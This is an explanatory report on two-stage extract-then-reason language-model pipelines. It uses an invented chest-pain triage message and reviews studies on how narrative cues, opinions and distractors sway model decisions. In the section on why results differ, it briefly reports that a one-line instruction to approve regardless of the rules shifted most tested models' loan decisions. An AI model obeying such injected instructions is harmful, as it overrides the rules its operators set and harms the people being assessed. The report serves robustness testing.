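# Extracting facts before a language model reasons: removing misleading narrative detail and measuring what is lost

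## How an extract-then-reason pipeline works

An extract-then-reason pipeline answers a question about a text in two steps. First, a language model reads the text and lists the facts that bear on the question. Then a language model or a fixed set of rules answers the question from that list alone. The pipeline suits texts that mix facts with story, such as a patient's message, a legal case file or a company report. It is meant to keep the story from swaying the answer, but a fact missing from the list cannot influence the answer either.

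In the rest of this report, the *source text* is the original writing. The *extractor* is the first step of the pipeline, the *fact record* is the list of facts it produces, and the *reasoner* is the second step.

### One message, two fact records

The following case is an invention for the purpose of illustration, answers included. A man writes to a clinic's online triage service, which decides how urgently patients need care:

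> I'm 58. My chest has felt tight for two hours and I'm sweating. My daughter says I always worry and it's probably heartburn. Last week was bad too. I ran out of my blood thinner, walked down to the pharmacy and found it closed. Should I see someone about this, or wait?

The extractor receives this message with an instruction to list the facts that bear on urgency and to leave out other people's opinions. A good fact record might read:

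1. Man, aged 58.
2. Chest tightness for two hours, still present.
3. Sweating.
4. Ran out of his blood thinner last week because the pharmacy was closed; no mention of a new supply.

The program then sends these four lines to the reasoner, together with the question of how urgently the man needs care. The answer comes back:

> Call an ambulance now. Chest tightness with sweating for two hours can mean a heart attack (facts 2 and 3). Tell the crew that you ran out of your blood thinner last week, because missing doses can allow a clot to form (fact 4).

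The daughter's opinion could not affect this answer. Fact 4 keeps the closed pharmacy, which might seem like mere narrative detail but shows that the man did not stop the medicine on a doctor's advice.

Now suppose that the extractor does a slightly worse job:

1. Man, aged 58.
2. Chest tightness for two hours, still present.
3. Sweating.

The daughter has gone, as she should. The medicine has gone too, because it came up in an anecdote about a bad week and the extractor treated the whole anecdote as background. The reasoner answers:

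> Call an ambulance now. Chest tightness with sweating for two hours can mean a heart attack (facts 2 and 3).

Both answers send the man to hospital, so comparing only their urgency would score the two records as equally good. But the crew that arrives after the second answer may not learn about the medicine. If his symptoms were milder, such as an ache that comes and goes, knowing about the medicine could decide whether he goes tonight or waits for an appointment.

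### What makes a cue misleading

The daughter's remark may be a *misleading cue*, which is a detail that changes a model's answer although it should not. Showing that a detail changes the answer requires different evidence from showing that it should not.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested whether statements much like the daughter's change the recommendations of OpenAI's health tool for the public. They added false reassurance ("My friend said it's nothing serious") or false alarm to written cases in which physicians considered either of two neighbouring levels of urgency reasonable. The recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 responses with such a statement, against 8 of 240 without one. Of these 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care. In cases with a single correct level, the statements had no significant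 effect. The invented message probably describes one of those clear cases, so a current model might well send the man to hospital whatever his daughter thinks. Such statements are more dangerous for patients whose symptoms are ambiguous.

Someone competent in the relevant field, such as medicine, law or accounting, has to judge whether a detail *should* change the answer. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used practising physicians as the standard and found that language models' recommendations changed more than the physicians' did when only the tone or the gender wording of patients' texts was altered. The judgement also depends on the question. If the clinic wanted to know whether anyone could stay with the man until the ambulance came, the daughter would belong in the record.

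### What the second call receives

A *language model call* is a single request in which a program sends text to a model and the model returns text. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's documentation for Claude developers, describes the service as stateless by default, so a program has to send the full history again with each request to continue a conversation. OpenAI also documents each text request to its models as independent and stateless. Chat applications resend the history out of the user's sight, which is why a chatbot appears to remember earlier messages.

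The pipeline depends on this property. The first call contains the man's message and the extraction instructions, and the second contains the fact record, the question and the answering instructions. Even if the same model handles both calls, the second includes nothing from the message except what the extractor wrote down.

A programmer can accidentally undo the separation, because both companies offer features for ordinary conversation that carry earlier text forward. With OpenAI's service, a program can link a request to an earlier one by passing the earlier request's identifier, or can attach both requests to a stored conversation. The model then works from the earlier text as well, and OpenAI bills that text again as input. Anthropic has a similar option in beta, called message threads. If the program uses any of these features to link the reasoner to the extractor, the reasoner also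 receives the original narrative, including the detail about the daughter.

Omitted details can also reach the reasoner less obviously, through the extractor's own reasoning. Many current models work through a problem in hidden text before they answer. For programs that manage a conversation manually, OpenAI advises sending back everything the model returned, which by default includes this reasoning in encrypted form. That is sound advice for a conversation, but in a pipeline it could give the reasoner whatever the extractor worked out about the daughter before leaving her out, so the program should forward only the fact record.

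### Why an instruction to ignore the daughter is weaker

A simpler remedy would be to keep one call and add an instruction to ignore relatives' opinions. This may reduce the influence of the daughter's heartburn theory without eliminating it, because a language model computes each word of its answer from all the text in the call, including both her words and the instruction. Adding the instruction takes almost no extra work and loses no facts, since the whole message remains available.

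In *System 2 Attention (Is Something You Might Need Too)*, Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023) gave the model LLaMA-2-70B trivia questions with a user's opinion attached, and it answered 62.8% correctly. Adding the instruction "Answer in an unbiased way" raised this to 71.7%. When the model first rewrote the text to remove the opinion, then answered from the rewritten text under the same instruction, it reached 80.3%, close to the 82.0% it scored on questions without an opinion. Accuracy fell to 74.5% when the second step included both the rewritten text and the original, so the opinion still lowered accuracy even when the model had a version without it.

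Models have changed considerably since LLaMA-2, so the sizes of these gaps are a poor guide to how a system built today would perform. More recent results on text suggest that prompting remains an unreliable remedy, at least for small models. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, padded test questions with irrelevant material and tried a prompting remedy on Qwen3-4B. With prompting, the model's average score fell from 35.7 to 34.8 when the padding was random documents and from 34.8 to 32.6 when it was unrelated chat, but rose from 24.6 to 25.0 when it was material written to resemble the question. The changes were larger for a second small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Prompting cut its score from 23.0 to 16.7 with unrelated chat but more than doubled it, from 6.3 to 14.4, with the material resembling the question. An instruction can therefore sometimes help a good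 deal, but a developer cannot assume in advance that it will.

Work on images offers an analogy, and perhaps a hint about the cause. *Back to the Question* (Huynh, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, by asking about one picture while showing five irrelevant ones alongside it. The extra pictures lowered the accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-VL, by 13.1 percentage points. Naming the right picture in the prompt recovered only 2.3 of those points, while removing the other pictures after the model had correctly chosen the relevant one recovered all of them. The researchers also blocked the connections through which the irrelevant pictures could affect the model's internal representation of the text. Doing this in the middle layers alone repaired 47% of the failures that the extra pictures had caused. This suggests that the extra pictures changed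 how the model represented the question, and that pointing to the right picture did not reverse the change. Whether a relative's opinion in a paragraph of text has the same effect is an open question.

The extractor still reads the whole message, including the cue, and could write "anxious patient, possible heartburn" into the record. The pipeline is based on the assumption that picking out facts is a narrower job than judging urgency, with less room for an opinion to do harm, and that a mistake in a short list is easier to catch.

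### Why the reasoner cannot recover an omission

The clinic will normally keep the man's message, and a nurse can open it at any time, but the message can affect the reasoner only if the program includes it in the model call.

The extractor *E* turns the source text *x* into a record *r* = *E*(*x*), and the reasoner *R* uses that record to produce an answer *y* = *R*(*r*). Let *x*₁ be the message above, and let *x*₂ come from a man with the same age and symptoms who has never taken a blood thinner. The poorer extractor turns both messages into the same three lines, so *E*(*x*₁) = *E*(*x*₂). The reasoner therefore receives identical input for the two men and, apart from random variation between runs, must give them identical answers. If they need different answers, at least one of them gets the wrong one. A stronger reasoner would not remove the problem, because it would receive the same three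 lines for both men.

A careful reasoner can reduce the harm from a missing fact. It might add a general request that the man, who knows what he has taken, tell the ambulance crew about any medicines, including any he has recently stopped. The reasoner still lacks the fact, and the request works only when someone is there to answer, which is not the case when a reasoner assesses ten thousand archived insurance claims overnight.

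A designer could also let the reasoner reopen the source text when the record looks incomplete. But rereading the text to recover the medicine would also expose the reasoner to the detail about the daughter, which extraction was meant to remove. And the three-line record above does not look incomplete, because nothing in it shows that the medicine is missing.

### How the pipeline differs from its neighbours

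Summarising also shortens a long text, but a summary covers the text as a whole, while a fact record includes only what is relevant to one question. A fair summary of the man's message would very likely mention the daughter, since her disagreement with him is part of what happened, and might well skip the pharmacy. The fact record should include the pharmacy and leave out the daughter. Someone reading a summary can also usually check the original, whereas the reasoner has only the fact record.

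In retrieval-augmented generation, the usual form of retrieval, a program searches an outside collection for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input. The clinic might use it to fetch a guideline on chest pain. The extractor instead removes material from a text it has already been given. The two methods are easy to combine, but retrieved passages normally keep their original wording, so retrieval alone does not remove opinion or story.

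Chain-of-thought prompting is the method most similar to the pipeline and the easiest to confuse with it. The model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it may well begin by listing the facts. But it does this in a single call that also contains the source text, so it can draw on either the text or the list. Weston and Sukhbaatar also tried the standard phrase "Let's think step by step" in their trivia test, and it did not help. In the pipeline, the reasoner can still work step by step, but only from the record.

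### Where the idea came from and what it is for

Extracting information from text is much older than language models. In this line of work, Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023) introduced the method of having a model rewrite its own input and then answer from the rewritten version alone. They wanted to stop models from echoing users' opinions, and their rewritten text was still ordinary prose. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) introduced the numbered list in *Focused Chain-of-Thought*, basing it on the way students write down the given quantities before solving a math problem.

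Struppek and colleagues aimed to reduce cost. Providers charge by the token, a word or fragment of a word, and models that reason at length can generate thousands of tokens on an easy problem. On arithmetic word problems, Struppek and colleagues cut the number of generated tokens to between a third and a half of the original, with about the same accuracy for all but the smallest model. But the extraction call also costs money, and Weston and Sukhbaatar noted that their own method needed more computation than answering directly. A pipeline saves money when the reasoning would otherwise run long, and saves less or nothing when the source text is short and the answer is one word.

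The three reasons to build such a pipeline are resistance to misleading cues, lower cost, and a record that people can inspect. When the reasoner cites its facts by number, as in the invented answers above, a nurse can check in seconds which facts the advice rests on and whether the message supports them. But checking every line of the record would not reveal the blood thinner, which the record omits, so she has to read the message to find it.

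## Test whether narrative detail sways the model

An extraction stage adds a model call and can lose facts, so it is worth building only if the narrative changes the model's answers. Published results range from almost no effect to the loss of more than half of a model's correct answers, depending on the model, the question and the kind of narrative. A developer therefore has to test the model they plan to use, on texts like the ones it will receive.

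### Hold the facts fixed and change the story

The test compares a model's decisions on texts that contain the same facts but different stories. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, used a mortgage case that shows how it works. An applicant wants to refinance, the lender's rule requires a credit score of at least 680, and the applicant's score is 672, so the correct decision is to deny. The model plays the loan officer and receives the case in three versions:

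- The emotional version adds a vivid account of insecure housing and personal danger.
- The neutral version adds a passage of nearly the same length about something unrelated, such as a botanical garden.
- The changed-fact version raises the credit score to 700, so the correct decision becomes approval.

A model that follows the rule denies the emotional and neutral versions and approves the changed-fact version.

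The test includes a neutral passage because extra text on any subject can change a model's answers. If the developer compared the emotional version with a bare list of facts, any difference could come from the story or from the longer prompt. Chun and Elkins kept the emotional and neutral passages within 10% of each other in length. The test also changes the credit score, because a model that denied every application would appear resistant to hardship stories. Only the version with a score of 700 would show that the model was ignoring the credit score as well.

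It is hard to write a story that contains no relevant facts. A loan applicant's account of hardship may mention a lost job, which affects their ability to repay, and a patient's distress may reflect how ill they are. The model may be right to change its decision because of such details. Someone who knows the field should therefore read each pair and confirm that both versions have the same correct answer.

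For the man with chest tightness, the developer could replace the daughter's heartburn theory with an invented neutral remark, such as "My daughter says the car park is full and it's quicker by bus." The changed-fact version could replace his symptoms with a request for more hay fever tablets, which should lower the urgency. The developer should also write a version in which the daughter is alarmed, and analyse it separately. Ramaswamy and colleagues recorded shifts in both directions almost equally often, so averaging them would have hidden most of the effect.

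### Decision drift and flip rate

*Decision drift* is the difference between the approval rates for the two versions:

Δ = *p*(emotional) − *p*(neutral)

The *flip rate* is the share of matched pairs in which the model makes different decisions on the emotional and neutral versions. It can be high even when there is no drift. Suppose that, among 100 applications, hardship stories turn 10 denials into approvals and 10 approvals into denials. The approval rate stays the same, so the drift is zero, but the flip rate is 20%.

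Wu (2026) found something similar in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, which had 20 models play jurors in made-up criminal cases, with and without a statement from the defendant. With the statement, GPT-5.5's verdicts were only 0.11 points harsher on average, on a severity scale from 0 to 15. But 8.8% of its verdicts became more lenient and 9.0% became harsher, so almost 18% changed. Across the 20 models, 68% to 86% of verdicts kept the same severity, and 15 models became harsher on average, although the statements were meant to win sympathy. These figures do not isolate the effect of emotion, because the statements also contained genuine defences, such as fear of retaliation, and Wu compared them with no statement rather than with a neutral one.

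Some decisions flip even when the text stays the same, because a model's answers vary from run to run. If a model approves an application in a fraction *p* of runs, two independent runs will disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 18% when *p* is 0.9 and 50% when *p* is 0.5. The developer should therefore measure this *rereading noise* by running the neutral version twice and counting how often the decision changes. Only flips in excess of this noise are evidence that the story had an effect.

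A very high flip rate can also come from matching responses incorrectly. In a follow-up using stories that another model had written to be as persuasive as possible, Chun and Elkins reported a drift of 0.6 percentage points but a flip rate of 43.2%, compared with 2.9% in their main experiment on the same nine cases. Three of those cases call for a favourable decision and six for an unfavourable one, so pairing responses at random across cases would produce disagreements about 44% of the time (2 × ⅓ × ⅔). Mismatched pairs could therefore explain the 43.2%, which makes it weak evidence that the stories changed the models' decisions.

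Detecting a small effect takes many responses. A developer needs about 4,350 independent responses per version to distinguish an approval rate of 53% from one of 50%, with the conventional 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a ten-point difference takes fewer than 400. Running the same few applications hundreds of times is a poor substitute for collecting more, because it shows only how the model treats those few.

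### Emotional stories had little effect under explicit rules

Chun and Elkins applied the test to three cases each in lending, emergency triage and grade appeals. They wrote each case at three levels of emotional intensity, in two writing styles and in the three versions described above, which made 162 prompts. They ran each prompt 20 times on eight models: GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3-0324, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-32B.

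The average drift was −0.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.4. The most emotional stories had no more effect than the mildest. In the changed-fact versions, where the decision should change, the models changed it at least 97% of the time in lending and triage, but only about half the time in two of the grade appeals. Steady decisions in those two appeals are therefore weaker evidence that the models resist narrative detail.

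The original prompts told the models that the story was inadmissible. When Chun and Elkins removed the instruction to ignore it, the drift was still only +1.0 points. In the hardest version, they also deleted the rules against considering personal narratives and placed the story among the facts, and the drift was +2.4 points. They considered this negligible because it was within the 3-point margin they had set. But the confidence interval ran from −1.1 to +5.8, which extends beyond that margin and beyond the 4 to 5 points they cite as a regulatory threshold for unequal treatment in lending. The evidence is therefore weakest for prompts that mix story and facts, as a patient's message does.

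Some evidence also suggests that the effect grows when the rule leaves room for judgement. In an additional case, the models had to decide whether a student had made "substantial progress", and the emotional story raised approvals by 8.2 points, though the interval, from −1.5 to +17.9, is too wide to settle the matter. By contrast, accounts of torture had no effect in a case that depended on whether an asylum application had arrived on time. Across the set of five immigration cases that included this one, the average drift was 0.8 points but Llama-3-8B's was 6.1, so a low average can hide a susceptible model.

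### Opinions and lookalike evidence did more harm

*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) tests whether a patient who arrives with a diagnosis in mind can sway a model. The study turned 1,273 multiple-choice questions from a medical exam dataset into conversations. GPT-4o-Mini played the patient, and the model under test asked questions for three rounds before choosing an answer. In the biased conversations, the patient believed one of the wrong answers, stressed whatever supported it and played down the rest.

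Accuracy fell for all six models. GPT-4o dropped from 82.3% to 73.8% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 72.8% to 65.8%. The smaller models lost far more. Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B and GPT-4o-Mini fell by about 20 to 26 points, and GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 64.0% to 25.0%, the accuracy expected from guessing among four options.

Between 47% and 81% of the errors matched the patient's theory. Zuo and colleagues compared this with the 33% expected if errors fell evenly on the three wrong options, but that baseline is too low. They had chosen the most plausible wrong answer as the patient's theory, and the model would pick that answer more often than the other wrong ones even if nobody argued for it. The fall in accuracy is better evidence that the patient swayed the model. It probably overstates the danger in ordinary consultations, since few patients defend a single theory so consistently. The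 patient's selective emphasis also changed how the facts came across, as well as adding an opinion.

Irrelevant material can also lower a model's scores when it contains no opinion. Lee and colleagues built a test called NoisyBench by adding distracting text to 11 existing sets of questions and tasks, which covered document search, reasoning, social bias and tool use. They checked that the added text did not accidentally help a model answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 77.8 without distractors, 70.8 with a random document, 62.5 with an unrelated chat and 48.0 with text that a model had written to resemble the question. The other models they tested, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, also did worse with distractors.

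The results behind the average were very uneven. With the lookalike text, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on competition mathematics fell only from 87.7 to 83.2, while its score on questions that require combining several documents fell from 84.0 to 33.0. Lee and colleagues used the harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to low scores, but an ordinary average would still have fallen sharply, from 80.2 to 57.0. They also found that as the distracting text became more similar to the question, accuracy declined and the models reasoned for longer. The models seem to have used the extra reasoning to assess whether the text was relevant, and often to have wrongly treated it as relevant.

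### A model can also underuse the later facts

In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked six models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5, and two sizes each of Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5) to assign one of five levels of urgency at several points in conversations between triage nurses and patients. The chief complaint, the patient's main reason for coming, usually emerges in the first few exchanges. Deleting the opening exchanges changed the models' agreement with the correct levels at every later point, while deleting exchanges from the middle hardly changed it. For the four models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the correct level became less probable as the conversation continued.

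An extractor must keep the chief complaint, which is not a misleading cue and is often the most important fact in the conversation. The models failed here by giving too little weight to what came afterwards, such as vital signs and medical history.

This result offers some support for turning a narrative into a record. Srirag and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The six models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 when given the hospital's structured records, and all did worse with the conversations for the same cases. The conversations evidently contained the necessary information, because three experienced clinicians scored at least 0.887 on a sample of 50. The best model scored 0.295 on the same sample when it could choose how long to wait before deciding. Presentation therefore seems to matter, but hospital staff had written the structured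 records, so the comparison doesn't show how well a model would do with a record that another model had extracted.

### The required answer format can change the result

Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 emergency responses (51.6%). Those responses covered only four written cases, two of asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The model had to answer with one of four letters, from A for staying at home to D for going to the emergency department immediately, and was not allowed to ask questions.

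In a reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the original cases to six other models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the four emergencies, they recommended too little urgency 17% of the time in the original format. The figure rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might phrase them and let the models answer freely, but was 21% when the models answered the same messages with a single letter.

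In every free-text error, the judges, which were also language models, had classed the recommendation as seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The replies typically told the patient to be seen that day and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a ketone test came back high. A four-letter scale cannot express such conditional advice. But on a different asthma case, having to choose a letter made Gemini 3.1 Pro look less safe. It recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely.

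Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that the models wrote a new answer for each format, so the differences may reflect changed advice as well as changed scoring. Their results weaken the 51.6% figure as an estimate of how often such tools fail, but they weaken the finding about friends' reassurances much less, because Ramaswamy and colleagues used the same format with and without the reassurance. The format alone cannot create a difference between the two versions, though it can hide or enlarge one. A four-level scale hides a change of tone within a level and turns a slight change near a boundary into a full step. The developer should therefore run the narrative test in the format the finished system will use.

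In their reply, Fraile Navarro and colleagues also tested two models on two clear emergencies, an asthma case and a ketoacidosis case. They gave each model all 16 variants of each case, varying the patient's race and gender, a barrier to getting care, and the presence of a reassuring or alarming statement. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 7 of the 16 asthma variants and 9 of the 16 ketoacidosis variants, and its answers varied particularly when a reassuring or alarming statement was present. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that narrative detail can sway a model even when the correct answer is clear.

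### Why the results differ so much

In the mortgage case, the prompt specifies which fact matters and what the threshold is. A score of 672 fails whatever else the text contains, so a model can dismiss the story without weighing it. Whenever DeepSeek R1, one of two models that Chun and Elkins tested for their reasoning, received an emotional story, it mentioned the story in its written reasoning and rejected it as irrelevant before applying the rule. A model choosing a diagnosis has no such rule and must weigh symptoms against each other, so an opinion can change its choice. This fits with Ramaswamy and colleagues' results for borderline cases, which suggest that a model is easier to sway when it is already uncertain.

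The cues differ as well. A hardship story invites sympathy, but a patient who insists on a diagnosis proposes an answer, and the lookalike text in NoisyBench resembles evidence. When Chun and Elkins inserted a one-line instruction to approve regardless of the rules, seven of the eight models complied, although they had resisted long hardship stories in the same study. The instruction shifted decisions by 51 points. None of these studies varied both the clarity of the rule and the kind of cue on the same cases, so it is uncertain how much each contributes.

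Stronger models were less easily swayed in Zuo and colleagues' consultations, but general ability doesn't reliably predict how easily a model is swayed. In NoisyBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score without distractors and lost 38% of it when the lookalike text was added, whereas gpt-oss-120b started lower and lost 30%. The models Zuo and colleagues tested are also several generations old. A developer whose model is newer than GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.6 should treat all these figures as reasons to test it, not as predictions of how it will perform. The tests should include many borderline cases, with some cues that propose an answer and others that appeal to sympathy.

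### Try the cheaper remedies first

An instruction is the easiest remedy to try, and Zuo and colleagues tested three in their biased consultations. Telling the model to consider all relevant medical aspects before answering raised accuracy for all six models, by 2.5 to 5.5 points. Telling it to look out for the patient's bias raised accuracy for four models, by up to 7.8 points, and lowered it for two. The instruction most similar to extraction told the model to separate objective data from subjective content before deciding. It helped two models slightly and harmed four, with GPT-4o-Mini losing 7 points. Evidently, asking for the separation within a single call does not guarantee its benefits. Making the models' output less random did not reliably help either.

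Zuo and colleagues then had a stronger reasoning model, o1-mini, read the whole conversation and give the final answer. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the interviewer, this raised accuracy in the biased consultations from 25.0% to 63.7%, which they describe as recovering 99% of the loss. But it also raised accuracy with unbiased patients, to 78.5%, so the patient's false theory still lowered accuracy by 14.8 points. With GPT-4o as the interviewer, the gap between unbiased and biased consultations grew from 8.5 points to 12.4. When o1-mini conducted the interview itself, the gap was only 2.1 points. Adding a second model offers limited protection if that model still reads the patient's story, probably because the transcript carries over the patient's framing and the first model's responses to it, as Zuo and colleagues also suggest.

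Another approach is to make the model consider the question from the opposite side. *DEFRAME* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) applies this to questions about social stereotypes, where a model may respond differently to "men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men". The model looks at an alternative wording, writes itself guidelines for a fair answer and then revises its first response. On the BBQ benchmark, this method reduced the difference between wordings by 92% and overall bias by 93%, averaged over eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families.

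The clinic could borrow the idea by asking the model to imagine that the daughter had been alarmed instead of dismissive, and then to reconsider. The gains might not be as large, though, because the BBQ questions that Lim and colleagues used leave out the information needed to choose between two people, so the correct answer is always "Unknown". A model can therefore improve on them by becoming more cautious, but a triage service has to choose a level of urgency. DeFrame also needs several steps for each answer, which removes much of its efficiency advantage over extraction.

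Training can teach a model to pick out useful material. Lee and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers and added a second reward, called RARE, for copying or paraphrasing the helpful part of the input while reasoning. With lookalike distractors, Qwen3-4B's average score rose from 24.6 to 31.5 with the answer reward alone and to 33.4 with RARE added. For the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, the corresponding scores were 41.6, 42.3 and 44.4. The paper also reports an average of 55.5 for Qwen3-4B with random documents, but the individual scores beside it average about 44.7. The gains are modest for the larger model, and achieving them requires access to train the model and examples in which the helpful passage is already known. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers made most results worse.

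Lee and colleagues also tested three methods that use a language model to refine prompts or organise notes for later use. The methods brought little improvement, often removed only part of the distracting material, and sometimes discarded information the task required. An extractor can also leave in distracting material or discard needed information.

Each remedy should go through the same test as the original system, including the changed-fact versions, because a remedy that makes the model disregard stories may also make it disregard facts. If the flip rate with the best simple remedy is close to the rereading noise, extraction has little left to correct. If the rate remains well above that noise, whether extraction is worthwhile depends on how often such cues appear in real messages and what the extractor would lose. The developer should keep the paired texts in either case, since the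 later four-cell test for cues that survive extraction uses them again.

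## Decide which details the reasoner needs

If tests show that narrative detail sways the model, the developer still has to decide what the extractor should keep. Leaving out a sentence may remove a misleading cue, a fact that decides the case, or both. Information theory limits what any fact record can achieve for an ideal reader, but language models are not ideal readers.

### A record cannot add information

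Let *X* be the source text, *Z* the fact record and *T* the correct answer. *Mutual information*, written *I*(*T*;*X*), is how much reading *X* reduces uncertainty about *T*, averaged over all the texts the system receives. The usual unit is the bit. If half of the patients who write to a clinic need care tonight, there is one bit of uncertainty before reading a patient's message, the same as for a fair coin toss. If the messages always settle the question, each provides one bit.

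The extractor writes the record from the text alone, so the record can depend on the patient's condition only through the text. For any such chain, the *data processing inequality* holds:

*I*(*T*;*Z*) ≤ *I*(*T*;*X*)

The gap between the two sides is *I*(*T*;*X*|*Z*), the information about the answer that the text would add for someone who already has the record. Suppose the extractor turns 100 different messages about a mild chest ache into the same three lines, and 20 of the patients need care tonight because they have run out of a blood thinner. Someone reading the messages could identify all 20, but someone reading only the records has 0.72 bits of uncertainty about each patient and can do no better than tell all 100 to wait, which is wrong for 20 of them.

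The inequality no longer applies if the extractor has another source of information. An extractor that looked up a patient's prescriptions in a pharmacy database could add a fact that the message did not contain. *PACE* (2026) lists external tools among the ways multi-agent AI systems can avoid the limit.

The two sides are equal when someone who has the record would learn nothing more about the correct answer from the text. Such a record is *sufficient*. A complete copy of the text is always sufficient, but a short sufficient record is hard to find. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in machine learning, notes that most probability distributions have no exact minimal sufficient statistic (the smallest possible summary that loses nothing). So in practice a short record usually loses some information, and the developer has to choose what to leave out.

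Whether a record is sufficient also depends on how the developer defines *T*. For the man with chest tightness and sweating, the three-line record that omits his blood thinner may be sufficient if *T* is only how urgent his case is, but not if *T* includes what he should tell the ambulance crew.

### An ideal reader never gains from a shorter text

Tran and Kiela (2026) prove this in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. Someone who has the full text can always write the record that the extractor would have written and answer from it as the reasoner would, making the same errors as the pipeline. The best possible use of the full text therefore has an error rate no higher than the best possible use of the record.

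An older theorem covers decisions in which some errors are worse than others. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a rational decision-maker never expects to do worse by using free evidence. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson had done so in a 1931 paper.

*The requirement of total evidence* (Schurz, 2025) illustrates the proof with an umbrella. The chance of rain tomorrow is 20%. Carrying an umbrella is worth 3 units if it rains and −1 if it doesn't, and leaving it at home is worth 0. Carrying it has an expected value of 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, so leaving it at home is better. But if the barometer has fallen, the chance of rain is 95% and carrying the umbrella is worth 2.8. If the barometer has not fallen, the chance is 15% and leaving the umbrella at home is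 still better. These probabilities imply that the barometer falls on one day in 16, so checking it is worth an average of 2.8/16, or 0.175 units a day. Checking can never be worth less than zero, because someone who would make the same choice after either reading loses nothing by looking. The general reason, given by the philosopher Schwarz, is that the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima.

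The theorem assumes that the evidence costs nothing and, as Schwarz notes, that the person will respond to it rationally. Neither condition holds when a language model reads a patient's message, because the provider charges for every token and the daughter's theory about heartburn can lead the model toward a wrong answer.

### A real model can gain

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, adapted mutual information to readers with limited abilities. They start with a set 𝒱 of the ways in which a reader is able to make predictions. *Usable information* is the improvement in the reader's best achievable predictions when the reader has the text:

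*I*<sub>𝒱</sub>(*X*→*T*) = *H*<sub>𝒱</sub>(*T*|∅) − *H*<sub>𝒱</sub>(*T*|*X*)

Here *H*<sub>𝒱</sub>(*T*|*X*) is the lowest average prediction error any method in 𝒱 can achieve with the text, and *H*<sub>𝒱</sub>(*T*|∅) is the lowest without it. The error for each case is the negative logarithm of the probability the method assigns to the correct answer. If 𝒱 contains every possible method, the formula gives ordinary mutual information.

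An encrypted message has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the original, because anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. But a reader who cannot break the code learns almost nothing from it. Decrypting the message adds a great deal of usable information without adding any mutual information. A good fact record could do the same for a model that reads narrative badly.

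Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality, while *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that it is not one, because the transformation only makes existing information easier to use. The two descriptions are compatible because the inequality still holds for mutual information and doesn't apply to usable information.

The definition also requires that a reader can always ignore an input, so usable information is never negative on average, though it can be negative for a single case. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains that a negative value means the model would have done better without the input. A trained model may not be able to ignore an opinion even when the prompt tells it to, so a misleading cue can do more harm in practice than the averages in this theory allow.

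Tran and Kiela's experiments give only partial support for splitting the work. Tran and Kiela compared a single model call with a chain of calls that broke a question into steps, giving both the same budget of reasoning tokens. With 1,000 tokens, the single call answered 41.8% of questions correctly and the chain 37.9%, averaged over four models and two sets of questions. For one of the models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they then replaced some of the input tokens with random words. The single call was still ahead when 30% of the tokens were replaced, but the chain was clearly better at 70%. When they instead added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, both systems did worse and the single call stayed slightly ahead.

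Those sentences resemble narrative detail more closely than random words do, so the result is evidence against assuming that any two-stage design will help. It leaves open whether extraction would help, because the chain divided up the reasoning without filtering the text. Weston and Sukhbaatar's rewriting step did filter the text, and it did better than a single call when the text contained a user's opinion.

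### How much to leave out

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, expressed the choice as an optimisation problem. In the notation used here, the best record is the one that minimises

*I*(*Z*;*X*) − β *I*(*Z*;*T*)

The first term is the amount of detail about the source text that survives in the record. The second is the amount the record reveals about the correct answer, multiplied by a number β that sets how much detail the designer will accept in exchange for one more bit of information about the answer. When β is zero, the best record is blank, and as β grows, the record becomes more detailed. Tishby and colleagues stress that no single value of β is right. They also make relevance depend entirely on the choice of *T*. In a recording of speech, for example, the relevant features depend on whether someone wants to identify the words or the speaker.

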